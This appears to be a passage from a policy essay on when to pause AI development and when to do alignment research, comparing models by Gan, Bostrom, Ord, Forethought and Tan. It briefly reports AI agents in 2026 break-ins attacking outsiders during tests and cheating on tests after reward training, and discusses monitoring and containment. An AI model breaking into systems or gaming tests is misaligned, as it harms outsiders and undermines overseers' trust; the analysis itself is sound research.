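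With a fixed delay alone, the remaining risk would depend on what the research achieved. One rule Gan studies limits the computing power companies may use for development, so that the takeoff lasts 30 months. If the research produced nothing, this rule would raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points because the exposure would last longer.

The yield would be hard to measure because it is the reduction in the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened. The closest substitutes are rates of milder failures. For example, when Anthropic recreated one of its break-ins, Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions much less often than Mythos 5. If developers published many such comparisons, along with the time and effort behind each improvement, regulators could roughly estimate how quickly research fixes known faults. They would still have to guess how far that estimate applied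 to unknown faults and much stronger systems.

Deciding to pause requires much less knowledge than giving a guarantee. At the start of Gan's takeoff, the current model adds a hazard of only 0.00235 a month. If development then continues along the same path, a one-month pause is worthwhile as long as the research done in that month removes more than about 0.17% of the hazard still ahead, roughly a fiftieth of the yield Gan assumes. Anyone who accepts the rest of the scenario should therefore expect an early pause to reduce the risk unless safety research is almost useless. This calculation leaves out the benefits customers lose and the chance that a rival catches up.

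### Acting before the answers arrive

Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, argues that developers should pause now, while basic disagreements about AI and its safety are still unresolved. He puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%, and he thinks that what people do in the next two to ten years will determine the outcome. He does not claim the figure is precise. It reflects those disagreements, which he does not expect anyone to settle until it is too late to change course.

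His doubts about current evidence explain why. The most direct evidence about whether a superhuman system can be controlled would come from building one. If it turned out to be uncontrollable, people might have no chance to use what they had learned. Waiting for experts to agree would then mean waiting until after the system had been built.

The 50% estimate is less convincing than the rest of the argument. An unresolved dispute doesn't make both outcomes equally likely, and someone just as unsure about the same questions could arrive at 10% or 80%. But even a much smaller chance of disaster could justify some delay if a mistake would be permanent and a pause could be ended at any time.

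A harder problem is that the argument also seems to apply at the end of the pause. If only a superhuman system can provide the decisive evidence, a year without one will not provide it. Irving answers that researchers can learn about such systems without building them, through mathematical models and small experiments designed to reproduce a problem expected later. The debates at OpenAI were one such experiment, since they exposed a weakness in a method intended for much more capable systems. If such work succeeds, a year of delay could help even though current models are a poor guide. Otherwise, developers would end the year with better versions of today's methods, but just as unsure whether those methods will work.

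## Which alignment research to do early and which late

Research done during a delay may be worth little if it comes too early. In 2015, Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese technology company Baidu, said he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason that he did not work on overpopulation on Mars, where nobody had yet set foot.

Other critics gave more specific reasons for waiting. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, wrote in 2024 that people needed at least a hint of how to design a system smarter than a house cat before they could work out how to control superhuman ones. He compared calls for urgent work to someone in 1925 demanding a way to control airliners that cross oceans at nearly the speed of sound. The economist Robin Hanson argued in 2017 that only a sudden takeoff would justify much work on AI risk so far in advance. If AI advanced gradually,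 he said, people could wait until they saw the problems clearly and had better tools for solving them.

In *Human Compatible* (2019), the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell replied to Ng that a better comparison was a plan to move humanity to Mars without considering what people would breathe, drink or eat there. Unlike an overpopulated Mars, AGI is a goal that several companies are spending enormous sums to reach.

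LeCun's comparison to jet airliners in 1925 still leaves room for useful early research. Nobody could have tested a jet airliner then, but engineers already knew from broken railway axles that metal cracks under repeated stress. Metal fatigue destroyed two of the first jet airliners, both de Havilland Comets, in 1954. An engineer who studied fatigue in 1925 was therefore doing useful work on jet safety without knowing what a jet would look like. However, that engineer could not have known to choose fatigue over the other things that can go wrong with an aircraft.

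### Waiting for a signal

Anyone who wants to start later needs a way to know when. Yudkowsky (2017), a co-founder of MIRI, argues in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* that no event will make it clear to everyone that the time has come. He begins with a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, in which smoke entered a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time, compared with 10% for students sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke.

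Yudkowsky concludes that people hold back because they are afraid of looking foolish. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke, since most alarms are false, but everyone knows that the others hear it too, so nobody is embarrassed to leave. He expects there to be evidence that AGI is approaching, but no similar signal that lets people act on it without embarrassment. After each advance, someone can reply that the task was easier than it had seemed, as people did when a computer beat the world chess champion.

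Yudkowsky also doubts that experts will see AGI coming. In 1901, Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, but they flew two years later. In 1939, the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, three years before he produced one. AI researchers may make the same mistake if they judge the distance to AGI by how hard their own work feels, because work at the frontier always feels hard. Yudkowsky once asked a panel of them to name the least impressive thing they were confident AI could not do within two years. Most of the panel had agreed that AGI was very far off, but after a silence, two of them answered tentatively.

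These examples show that experts can be badly surprised, but not how often, because Yudkowsky picked cases in which a technology arrived earlier than experts expected. Predictions that human-level AI was close have been failing since the 1960s. He accepts that people who say "fifty years" are sometimes right, and argues only that they would feel equally sure if they were wrong. That is a reason to start alignment research before there is a clear signal, but not evidence that AGI is near.

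Yudkowsky also reports Russell's example that if astronomers spotted an alien spaceship due to land in thirty years, people would start thinking about it that day. He adds that anyone who preferred to wait should be able to produce a schedule of what to begin and when. The arrival of AGI is less certain than that of a visible spaceship, but it is fair to ask for a schedule, and Ng's remark does not provide one.

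Yudkowsky's prediction of continued disagreement has held up so far, as the argument over Astra shows. But OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their work after the 2026 break-ins, even though no one had settled whether the agents were AGI. A specific failure can therefore prompt some of the response that an alarm would, at least from the company responsible.

### Ord's case for doing some work early

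Hanson's objection is harder to answer, because he can grant that early work has some value and still say that the same effort would achieve more later. Ord takes this possibility seriously in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014). He argues that the further away a threat is, the harder it is to tell what form it will take.

Suppose a researcher spends ten years on making self-improving AI safer. She may discover that some other risk mattered more, that she had studied the wrong part of the AI problem, or that mainstream AI researchers would have done the same work anyway. If she had waited, she could have chosen better. Nearsightedness about which work will matter is therefore a reason to do specific research late.

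One reason to do some work early is what Ord calls course setting, which means finding out whether a whole effort is heading in the wrong direction. If a field is training hundreds of people to solve the wrong problem, it is better to discover this before they have spent their careers on it. Self-improvement is also most useful early. A researcher who learns statistics at 25 can use it for forty years, and an organisation that becomes more efficient benefits for as long as it lasts.

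Early effort can also go into increasing the resources available for later work. Money invested in the stock market might pay for twice as much work two or three decades later, and recruiting can do much better because recruits can recruit others. Ord thinks one early hour of building a movement could well produce a hundred hours of later work, but he warns that a movement that grows too fast may lose sight of its values or collapse.

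Ord gives two rough estimates of how much timing matters. Specific research in 2014 might have less than a tenth of the value of the same research later. An early hour spent on growth or finding a better direction might produce ten times as much value. If both estimates use the same later work as their baseline, an hour of recruiting in 2014 would be worth about a hundred hours of specific research that year. Ord did not derive either number from data, so they are best read as a claim that timing can matter as much as the choice of topic.

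He allows some exceptions, because early research on a specific problem can reveal whether a risk is real, make the subject respectable to other academics, or give a young movement something concrete to show. These benefits come from the research's effect on direction and growth, even if nobody uses the results.

Specific alignment research done early has a mixed record. Logical induction has had little influence on current systems, as Ord might have predicted. But it would probably have been a mistake to wait for language models to become useful before inventing training from human feedback.

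Ord relied on a survey of 174 experts whose median estimate for a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among a subgroup of leading researchers. He therefore assumed that most of the danger lay 25 to 35 years away. In 2026, his own median for AI that transforms the world is 2038. The milestones differ somewhat, but the expected date has hardly changed, while the wait has fallen from 26 years to 12. Other forecasters now expect a much shorter wait.

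That changes what follows from his argument. A field that grows 26% a year, as technical AI safety recently has, becomes ten times as large in a decade but only 1.6 times as large in two years. Researchers can also see much more of the problem than they could in 2014, since today's agents already cheat on tests and break into computers. Both changes favour specific research over recruiting. Ord expected something like this. He suggested that the best career advice might shift over the decades from building a movement to gathering flexible resources, and then to specialist technical work.

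### Research that more people cannot speed up

Ord's last reason for starting early is serial depth. Deep research may have to be done in sequence, just as a skyscraper's ninth storey must be built before its tenth, however many workers are available. If a theory needs six results, each of which takes a year and depends on the one before, a hundred researchers will still need about six years, and hiring another hundred will not help if AGI arrives in four.

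Ord was less certain about this factor than any other. The examples he knew from business involved a couple of years at most, which would hardly justify starting decades ahead. Nate Soares of MIRI gives this factor much more weight. In a 2022 essay, *A note about differential technological development*, he distinguished alignment work that many people can do in parallel from work that needs a long series of insights.

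Soares concluded that research that helps with both alignment and capabilities may add to what people know about safety, but if it also brings AGI closer, it leaves less time for serial work, and that time can't be recovered. Training from human feedback is a possible example, since it probably attracted investment. On Soares's view, such a method could do more harm than good even if it worked as intended.

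His conclusion depends on how much of alignment is serial, which is difficult to know in advance. Anyone who could list the six results a theory needed would already have done much of the work. A field can also work around a slow step, as engineers often do when they lack a complete theory.

The distinction matters more when AI systems can do research. The agents that Chen and colleagues tested could already reduce known failures within hours, so people may lose little by postponing experiments of that kind. But people should choose which failures to measure and build the benchmarks early, because the later experiments depend on them. AI may also shorten the stages of serial research, though this will be harder where only a person can tell whether a stage has succeeded.

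### A burst of progress once AGI exists

Some research may have to wait for AGI itself. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, divides the future into phases in which safety research progresses at different speeds. He expects moderate progress before AGI, when researchers can study weaker systems and develop theories but do not know which designs will matter.

Once developers have an AGI they could release, researchers can test the system itself in closed environments, increase its abilities slowly while watching what goes wrong, and perhaps use it to help with the research. Bostrom expects very rapid progress for a few weeks or months, then slower but still fast progress for about a year. Once the easier problems are solved, he expects progress to return to its pre-AGI rate for several years, then become very slow and depend on fundamental advances.

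Because of these phases, he advises developers to be "swift to harbor, slow to berth". They should often reach AGI quickly and then pause before releasing it, usually for months or a few years. In some versions of the model, it is worth speeding up the work before AGI to reach the productive period sooner. In one case where AGI would otherwise take five years, the best plan is to launch it after 1.3 years.

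The burst is a reasonable but untested assumption. Doctors, similarly, learn more about a disease from patients than from guessing about it before anyone has caught it. However, if the burst lasted only weeks, researchers could waste it hiring staff and building test environments. So even on Bostrom's view, a good deal of work has to come early.

Testing is an example. In another version of his model, developers test an AGI each time research has cut its risk by a fifth. A system with a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe fails the test 30% of the time. Such tests can identify a terrible system, which fails repeatedly, but they cannot reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% risk. Developers can still do better by responding to the results than by fixing a launch date, if they are willing to delay when a system fails. Better tests would make the pause more valuable, and researchers can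 work on them before AGI exists.

### Why fast and slow progress both favour an earlier launch

In Bostrom's model, people should wait longest to launch AGI when safety research progresses fairly slowly, and should launch sooner when it progresses very fast or very slowly.

The reason is that people die while they wait. Bostrom assumes that the average person has 40 years left without superintelligence. If superintelligence goes well, it cures ageing and most diseases, and life expectancy rises to about 1,400 years, which is what people would have if everyone kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. If the only choice were to launch now or never, launching would lengthen the average life as long as

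(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

where x is the chance that AI kills everyone. This holds for any x below about 97%. If success added only 20 years, giving people 60, the limit would be 33%.

When people can also choose the date, they must compare another year of research with another year of ordinary deaths. Let m₀ be the yearly chance of dying before AGI (1/40, or 2.5%), and m₁ the chance afterwards (1/1,400). If research lowers the AI risk at a rate r, waiting lengthens the average life as long as

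x > (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

This resembles the earlier condition for waiting, x > m / (m + r), but the background hazard now includes deaths from old age and illness. For an AGI that would carry a 50% risk today, the simplest form of the model gives these results:

| Yearly fall in AGI risk | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | About 20 months | 1% |
| 10% | About 9 years | 19% |
| 2% | None | 50% |

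The longest waits come when research reduces the risk steadily but takes years to do it. If the risk falls by 90% a year, 20 months of research remove nearly all of it, so there is little reason to wait longer. If it falls by 2% a year, the first year of waiting makes AGI only one percentage point safer. During that year 2.5% of people die, and an immediate launch would have had an even chance of saving them.

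The bottom row is an uncomfortable result. Because research is going badly, the best option in the model is to launch with an even chance of killing everyone. If the starting risk were above the 97% limit and research achieved nothing, the best option would be never to launch. Bostrom also considers people who care less about the distant future or are averse to gambling with their lives. Either trait usually lengthens the best wait somewhat. If doctors found a treatment for ageing without superintelligence, the best wait could become much longer, because fewer people would die in the meantime.

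### Counting only people alive today

Bostrom says he considers only the interests of people who already exist and leaves future generations for later work. This choice largely determines how long people should wait under his model. If the aim were only to keep humanity alive, and other dangers posed a 0.1% risk to humanity each year, the wait in the 10% row of the table would be about 38 years instead of nine.

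In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Häggström is shocked by this restriction from a philosopher whose earlier work helped found longtermism, the view that the distant future matters enormously. He accuses Bostrom of giving himself an excuse, because if anyone objects to the reckless policy, Bostrom can say he was only working out what follows from one perspective. The accusation seems a little unfair, since the restriction is in the subtitle of Bostrom's paper, but Häggström is right that a policymaker could take the results and forget the assumption.

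Häggström also objects that Bostrom mostly measures how long and how well people live, whereas many living people also care about their grandchildren's descendants. He thinks ordinary people would not accept even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse in exchange for living to 1,000. He offers no survey, but Bostrom should have some evidence that people would accept the 50% risk his model allows.

Häggström objects most strongly to Bostrom's silence on consent. He accepts that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, so he asks for a solid majority of the world's population. Bostrom could answer that people also die while AGI is delayed, about 170,000 a day, without having consented to wait. This is a serious point, but it does not explain why a company should decide for everyone. Living people would not even agree among themselves, since by Bostrom's own reasoning the old and the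 sick should want AGI earlier than the young and healthy.

This dispute is mainly about when to launch AGI and has less effect on the order of research. Someone who cares about future generations can still accept that some problems are easier to solve with the real system available, but would want a much longer pause to solve them.

### When a later pause works better

Gan's model gives a more precise answer about when research should wait for stronger systems. Gan considers when developers should start a 12-month pause during the takeoff. They would move computing power from capability research to safety research for the length of the pause, then resume the same path of development.

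An early pause protects more of the development that follows. A late pause may allow better research, because researchers have stronger models to study and to help them, and what they learn has less time to go out of date. A later start is better only if its extra protection afterwards outweighs the protection lost before it, together with any extra danger during the pause itself. Gan tests four cases, each of which would carry a 75% chance of catastrophe without a pause:

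| Research productivity by the end | Early knowledge that survives | Best start | Risk with an immediate pause | Risk with the best start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | All | Month 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Three times as high | All | Month 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Unchanged | Half | Month 2.1 | 31% | 31% |
| Three times as high | Half | Month 9.2 | 30% | 27% |

Waiting makes a noticeable difference only when stronger models make research more productive and knowledge gained early would have lost value. Higher productivity alone does not justify waiting, because lasting knowledge is worth having from the start. Even when both conditions hold, pausing immediately is only about three percentage points worse than pausing at the best time.

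Waiting too long is a worse mistake in this scenario. Three quarters of the danger comes in the last three months of an 18-month takeoff. In a version of the model where research productivity stays constant and knowledge lasts, an extra month spent on the usual amount of safety research stops being worthwhile at about month 16. By then the current system is dangerous to keep running, and little development remains that new research could make safer.

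*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) finds a similar advantage in early work when the computing power for safety research is diverted from serving customers and development does not slow down. Concentrating the extra research near the start cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, while customers lose 11.5% of the value they would have received from services during the takeoff. Knowledge gained early protects more of what follows, and customers give up less at that stage because the models are weaker. As before, early research could lose its advantage if safety research became more productive quickly enough.

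Gan's results seem to contradict Bostrom's advice to hurry to AGI and then pause, mainly because their models make different assumptions about when danger arises. In Bostrom's basic model, an AGI can cause a catastrophe only when developers launch it, so researchers can study it for months beforehand without adding to that risk. In Gan's model, every advance is dangerous, and so is every month that a powerful system is in use, even inside the company.

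The 2026 break-ins support Gan on this point, because the agents attacked outsiders during developers' own tests. Hurrying to AGI to study it makes sense only if developers can contain it during that study. Secure test environments, monitoring and other containment methods are therefore strong candidates for early research, since they have to work before the productive period begins.

The takeoff in Gan's model begins when AI can already automate software engineering, so even the earliest research in the model comes late by the standards of Ord's 2014 essay. His results therefore don't show whether people should have started alignment research decades ago.

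### Planning without a date

This advice is harder to follow without knowing when AGI will arrive. In *Broad Timelines* (March 2026), Ord argues that people should plan for a wide range of dates instead of choosing between short and long timelines. His median for transformative AI is 2038, but his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years. By transformative AI he means, roughly, a system that could take over the world if it were misaligned and that doubles the rate of scientific progress. In July 2026, he told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that his median was unchanged, though he could not rule out transformative AI arriving within the next nine months.

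Ord wants governments to hedge against uncertainty about when AGI will arrive by preparing for an early arrival somewhat more than its probability alone would justify, because the world would be least ready then. He compares people who plan around the date they like best to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. Governments also can't wait for the uncertainty to clear, because it will probably last until AGI is almost here.

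But Ord suspects that people already working on AI safety have gone too far in that direction and neglect projects that take years to produce results. His example is a book, which needs about five years to have much effect. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about 1 in 5, so a new book keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have had. The same reasoning applies to a doctorate or a new field of research.

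Long timelines also make it riskier to rely on the details of today's technology. Large language models did not exist nine years before Ord's essay, and developers may have replaced them nine years after it. Ord regards the readable chain of thought in current models as an extraordinary safety advantage. Research on monitoring it could be extremely valuable if AGI arrives in 2028, but it might be useless in 2035 if later systems no longer reason in words. A theory of how training produces wrong goals is less likely to help by 2028 but more likely to still apply if designs change.

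*Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), by the research organisation Forethought, compares the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045 as possible dates for fully automated AI research. It uses "leverage" to mean the good that a given effort would do if a particular date turned out to be right. Leverage is separate from the probability of that date, and people need both to decide where to put their effort.

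For experienced researchers who can start at once, Forethought accepts the common view that leverage is highest if AGI comes soon, because the risk is greater and fewer people are working on it. Funders are in a different position because new projects and newly trained researchers could not make good use of tens of billions of dollars by 2027. By 2035, resources that grow by 10–25% a year would be about two to six times as large as in 2027, and money might be able to buy the work of well-controlled AI researchers for long periods.

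Leverage also depends on how good the future would be without an AI takeover. Preventing a takeover achieves less if a small group then seizes power. In Forethought's two main estimates, the future is about 30% and 50% more valuable if automated research arrives in 2035 rather than 2027, mostly because a slower transition makes such a seizure less likely. Both estimates rank 2045 below 2035 because China would be more likely to lead. These are guesses about politics decades away, and Forethought says it could easily have ranked the dates differently on another day.

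Forethought concludes that work on preventing a takeover probably has the most leverage if AGI is 2 to 10 years away. It favours longer timelines for work on improving the future after a takeover has been avoided, such as preventing coups, because humanity is more likely to survive to benefit if AGI comes later.

### Dividing a budget between dates

Suppose a foundation wants to divide $10 million for alignment research among Forethought's three dates. For each date, it needs to estimate the probability and the leverage, then multiply them to find how much weight the date should get.

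Ord reports that Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project gives a 28% chance that AI as good as top experts will arrive in the current American presidential term, a 48% chance that it will arrive in the two terms after that, and a 24% chance that it will arrive later. These periods correspond roughly to 2027, 2035 and 2045. For those years, the lower of Forethought's two sets of estimates for the value of the future is 0.044, 0.068 and 0.043, or 1, 1.55 and 0.98 times the 2027 value. The foundation must also estimate how much risk its money would remove. In this example, it assumes that the same sum works equally well for 2027 and 2035 but half as well for 2045, when many other funders will be active.

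| Date | Probability | Relative value of the future | Relative risk reduction | Product | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 28% | 1 | 1 | 0.28 | $2.5 million |
| 2035 | 48% | 1.55 | 1 | 0.74 | $6.5 million |
| 2045 | 24% | 0.98 | 0.5 | 0.12 | $1.0 million |

The foundation should put everything into 2035, which has the highest product, only if every dollar is as useful as the last. Later dollars usually achieve less because the best projects get funded first. The table is based on the assumption that each doubling of the money for a date buys the same further reduction in risk. The benefit of one more dollar for a date is then proportional to that date's product divided by the money already allocated to it. The best division makes this benefit equal for all three dates, so the foundation should divide its budget in proportion to the products.

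The result depends heavily on the forecast. Kokotajlo and his colleagues now expect AGI earlier than they did. If the probabilities were 60%, 30% and 10%, the foundation would put $5.4 million into the earliest date, $4.2 million into 2035 and $0.4 million into 2045. A team of experienced researchers dividing their own time might keep the original probabilities but expect to reduce risk twice as much if AGI came by 2027. They would then give that date 39% of their effort instead of 25%.

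The foundation should spend some of its money for 2035 now on doctoral students, theories that need several stages of work, and finding out which failures to measure, because these take years to produce results. It can keep the rest for experiments on systems that don't exist yet. The money for 2027 should go to work that developers can use almost immediately, such as better monitoring of their agents and more secure test environments.

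## How waiting can leave the risk unchanged or raise it

A year without AGI can allow plenty of safety research and still leave the world in more danger, because AGI may then arrive more suddenly, under the control of more groups, or through a less safe method. Bostrom, who often favours a short pause before release, warns that badly run pauses could do more harm than good. Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development* lists ways he thinks a pause could backfire, including secret development, militarisation, cheating on agreements, and a pause that never ends.

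### Delay from difficulty and delay by choice

AGI can be late because it is hard to build, or because the people who could build it hold back. If it is hard to build, developers still use better chips and algorithms as soon as they have them, so few improvements go unused. But if developers hold back, chips and algorithms may keep improving while training is paused, and developers may have many unused improvements to apply at once when training resumes.

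If AGI is late because one idea is missing, computing power can keep growing while researchers look for it, and the discovery could then have a sudden effect. A deliberate pause allows much less computing power to build up if it also stops that growth.

### How a pause can end in a jump

An overhang is a stock of unused computing power or other inputs that builds up during a delay and allows a sudden jump afterwards. In Gan's example, a developer's computing power doubles every six months, so after a year's pause it has four times as much. Research speed rises with the square root of computing power, so the developer resumes at twice its old pace.

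Gan's equations imply that a 12-month pause at the start shortens the takeoff that follows from 18 months to just over 11, so the pause delays the end by only about five months. The developer also covers the upper half of the capability range, where most of the danger lies, in 2.1 months instead of 2.9.

A faster takeoff is not always more dangerous. Gan finds that an early pause lowers the chance of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points even if safety research achieves nothing during it, because the developer spends less time with each dangerous system in use. But a pause that begins after about month 12.8 raises the risk, because the system that stays in use during the pause is already quite dangerous.

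The calculation also assumes that the monthly danger from building new systems rises in proportion to the pace, so the total stays the same. If doubling the pace instead quadrupled the monthly danger, the total would double. This could happen if people had too little time to find a fault in one system before the next arrived. Gan reports that the AI Futures Project fears something similar at the end of an international agreement, when countries could suddenly use all the computing power they had left idle.

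A fast restart also leaves less time for safety research. The earlier estimate, that a year of research removes 64% of later hazard, was based on developers resuming at their old pace. If they catch up instead, safety researchers have only about five extra months before the most powerful system arrives, and the same research effort removes about 36% of the hazard at that point.

Developers do not have to use everything they accumulate during a pause. They could follow their old path a year late, as in Gan's plan for meeting both a risk ceiling and a deadline. A regulator could require this, but it would have to enforce the rule just when every developer was tempted to speed up. Limiting the supply of new chips during the pause would reduce this temptation.

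Inputs other than computing power can also build up. *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* separates investment, hardware efficiency and software efficiency, and assumes that developers can use up one overhang only by enlarging the others. In this simple model, pausing software improvements shortly before AGI could greatly increase the maximum speed of takeoff, because developers could run more AI researchers from the start. A rule that banned better algorithms but allowed larger data centres might therefore backfire.

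### Altman's case for an early AGI

In February 2023, Sam Altman used the overhang to argue against waiting. He wrote in OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* that many people at the company thought the safest combination was a short timeline and a slow takeoff. If AGI came early, less spare computing power would be available for a sudden jump in capabilities, and coordination would probably be easier. A slow takeoff would give people time to solve safety problems by experiment and to adapt.

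The argument works best if the supply of chips grows at the same rate whatever AI developers do. But impressive AI systems attract investment that pays for more chips, so hurrying can add to the stock that Altman wanted to keep small. A year after his essay, the Wall Street Journal reported that he was seeking trillions of dollars to expand chip production, which was hard to reconcile with a worry about too much computing power.

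Forethought instead expects a later AGI to be followed by a slower takeoff, for two reasons. First, if each improvement in AI takes more work, AGI arrives later and progress beyond it is also slower. Second, AI can speed up its own development by improving software, designing better chips, or helping to make more chips. Software is the quickest of these to improve and probably the first that AI will automate. An AGI built in 2027 would therefore probably improve itself mainly through software, whereas one built in 2045 might depend more on new chip factories, which take years to build.

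Altman and Forethought can both be right, because their arguments apply to different kinds of delay. If AGI is late despite everyone's efforts, progress is probably hard and may stay hard after AGI arrives. A pause does not make the remaining steps any harder. A technical obstacle is therefore some reason to expect a slow takeoff, but a pause during which computing power keeps growing is not.

### More developers and a shrinking lead

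A longer wait also gives more developers time to build powerful systems. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) estimates that 103 to 306 models will pass a training threshold of 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028. The EU uses this threshold to identify general-purpose models that may pose systemic risks. One company can release many such models, and the most advanced systems will be far above the threshold by then, so the figure is not a count of competitors for AGI. But regulators who rely on a fixed threshold will have many more systems to supervise.

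Forethought's two estimators think a longer wait for AGI makes war and other catastrophes somewhat more likely. One puts the chance of avoiding them over about a century at 98.5% if AI research is fully automated by 2027 and 95.5% if that happens by 2045. The other's estimates for the same dates are 97% and 95%. Both call their numbers guesses. Forethought also weakly expects the wider spread of AI before AGI to do more good than harm, because governments would learn to use it and defences against misuse could improve.

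A leading country that pauses alone can also lose its lead. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) considers a follower six months behind that at first gets 81% of its progress from ideas that spread from the leader. When the leader stops, the follower has less and less to copy, so it needs 12 months to catch up. The leader can pause for almost a year and stay ahead. If it pauses for longer, the next advance comes from a rival whose safety research, in Gan's scenario, is half as productive.

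A joint pause avoids this problem if each country can discover cheating soon enough to respond. But as computing power grows, a secret project could catch up with the leader more quickly. In Gan's scenario, catching up would take 12 months at the start of the pause, 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 months after two.

Gan gives each outcome a value. A country gets 2.5 if both countries keep the agreement, 3.2 if it cheats successfully, and 1 if it is caught in time and the race resumes. Cheating stops being worthwhile when the chance of being caught in time reaches 32%, because a 68% chance of 3.2 and a 32% chance of 1 are together worth about 2.5, the same as keeping the agreement.

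As the time to respond shrinks, inspectors have to work harder to maintain that 32%. Each country gains 1.5 from cooperating instead of racing, so it will not pay more than that for monitoring. With the costs Gan assumes, monitoring becomes too expensive after 18.9 months. Halving the cost would extend the limit to 31.8 months, while doubling it would make the agreement unworkable from the start. If both countries also committed to the same safety research and could verify it, the agreement could last 25.5 months.

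These limits are much shorter than the five-year pause in Plan A, a proposal by the AI Futures Project under which the United States and China would stop in 2035 and resume in 2040. However, Gan chose the values for illustration and says no evidence guides the most important of them. The model also treats being overtaken as a decisive loss, even though the original leader still finishes the takeoff first in the same scenario. An agreement that limited new chips as well as training would last longer, because growing computing power shortens the time to respond. It would also leave a smaller overhang.

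### Why each developer counts only part of the danger

Companies in the same country have a similar problem. In Gan's racing model, a catastrophe caused by any of three companies destroys the future value of all three. A company that speeds up considers only its own third of that loss, but it keeps the full benefit of arriving sooner and has a better chance of winning customers from the other two.

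If the companies acted together, they would accept another month of delay as long as it lowered the cumulative hazard by at least 0.0025. A company that counted only its own loss would require a reduction of 0.0075. If it also counted the customers it could win by arriving first, it would require 0.083, or 33 times as much as the group. Each company would therefore reject many delays that would benefit all three.

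The table gives Gan's scenario figures for different numbers of companies, and for a common rule that sets the same pace for everyone.

| Arrangement | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Two companies racing | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three companies racing | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five companies racing | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three under a common rule, with at most 12 months' delay | 30 months | 47% |
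| Three under a common rule, with no deadline | 69 months | 6% |

The 18 months and the 75% are inputs to the scenario, so the contrast between 75% and 6% is not a forecast. Gan adjusted the strength of competition until the model reproduced the 18-month pace. If racing carried a 25% risk instead, the common rule would lower it to about 4%. The rule is also drastic, cutting the share of computing power that goes to capability research from 50% to 0.06%. The takeoff finishes within six years only because computing power keeps growing so fast.

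One company can achieve much less alone. If it adopts the 0.06% share, its rivals cut theirs only from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls to 57%. Gan expects little more from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that six companies signed in September 2026. The accord provides for safety controls and audits but does not limit the speed of development. If audits led every company to spend a quarter of its computing power on safety, the risk under racing would fall to 54%, compared with 4% under a common rule with the same safety spending.

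Complete openness would also slow the race in this model. If every company published its discoveries at once, none could get ahead, and each would have as much reason to slow down as the group does. But real companies publish late and keep some work secret, and openness would help foreign rivals.

### A race in which the danger cancels out

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches an even bleaker result. Two players race to deploy AGI, and the chance that it is aligned rises with the time spent on safety research:

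π = 1 − exp(−λτ)

Here τ is the research time and λ is the rate of learning. If λ is 0.1 a year, π reaches 50% after about seven years.

Let V be the value of an aligned AGI, I the cost of deploying it, and D the loss each player suffers in a catastrophe. If the winner takes everything, the payoffs are

leader: πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower: −(1 − π)D

A player faces the same expected loss from a catastrophe whether it leads or follows, so that loss doesn't affect the choice between them. Leading is better whenever πV exceeds I. With π at 50% and a cost I of 10, a player with a rival deploys once AGI is worth 20, whether the loss from a catastrophe would be 100 or 1,000. A player without a rival would wait until AGI was worth 120 if the loss were 100, or 1,020 if it were 1,000.

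The companies in Gan's model take a third of the danger into account, whereas the players in Tan's ignore all of it. Tan assumes that if one player holds back, the rival will deploy an equally dangerous system, so holding back does not make anyone safer. If the rival would also wait, both would avoid the danger for the time being, and its size would again affect their decisions. Tan cites a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which mutual restraint is stable before a race begins, provided that the harm from misalignment exceeds the advantage of being first. Tan's result therefore applies best to a race that both sides think they can no longer stop.

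Players who think they are safer than their rivals have even more reason to hurry. Suppose a player believes that its own AGI has a 50% chance of being aligned and its rival's only 40%. If a catastrophe means a loss of 100, getting there first reduces the expected loss by 10, which is enough to cover the cost of deployment. The player would then deploy even an AGI with no commercial value, and a worse catastrophe would give it a stronger reason to do so.

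Safety research still helps in Tan's model. If π rises from 50% to 90%, a player in a race deploys when AGI is worth about 11, and a player without a rival when it is worth about 22, so the two thresholds are much closer. Tan would close the remaining gap by sharing the prize or making developers liable for the harm. With π at 50% and a catastrophe that costs 100, the loser would need about 45% of the prize, which few winners would offer willingly. Nobody can sue after human extinction, but Tan argues that liability could still deter developers, because they cannot know in advance whether humanity would survive a failure.

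### A change of method

AGI will probably use current methods if it comes soon, but after a long wait it may use methods that developers find harder to align. Today's models learn first from an enormous amount of human writing. Forethought suggests that this may make them unusually safe, because they already understand human values well when developers start training them to act on those values. A system that learned from scratch by playing a strategy game such as StarCraft would not start with that understanding.

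A system can understand human values without following them. The agents in the 2026 break-ins were built on current kinds of models. They probably learned to cheat from the reward-based training that developers add after a model has learned from text. As developers do more of this training, models could lose some of the advantage of learning from people, even if no one invents a new method.

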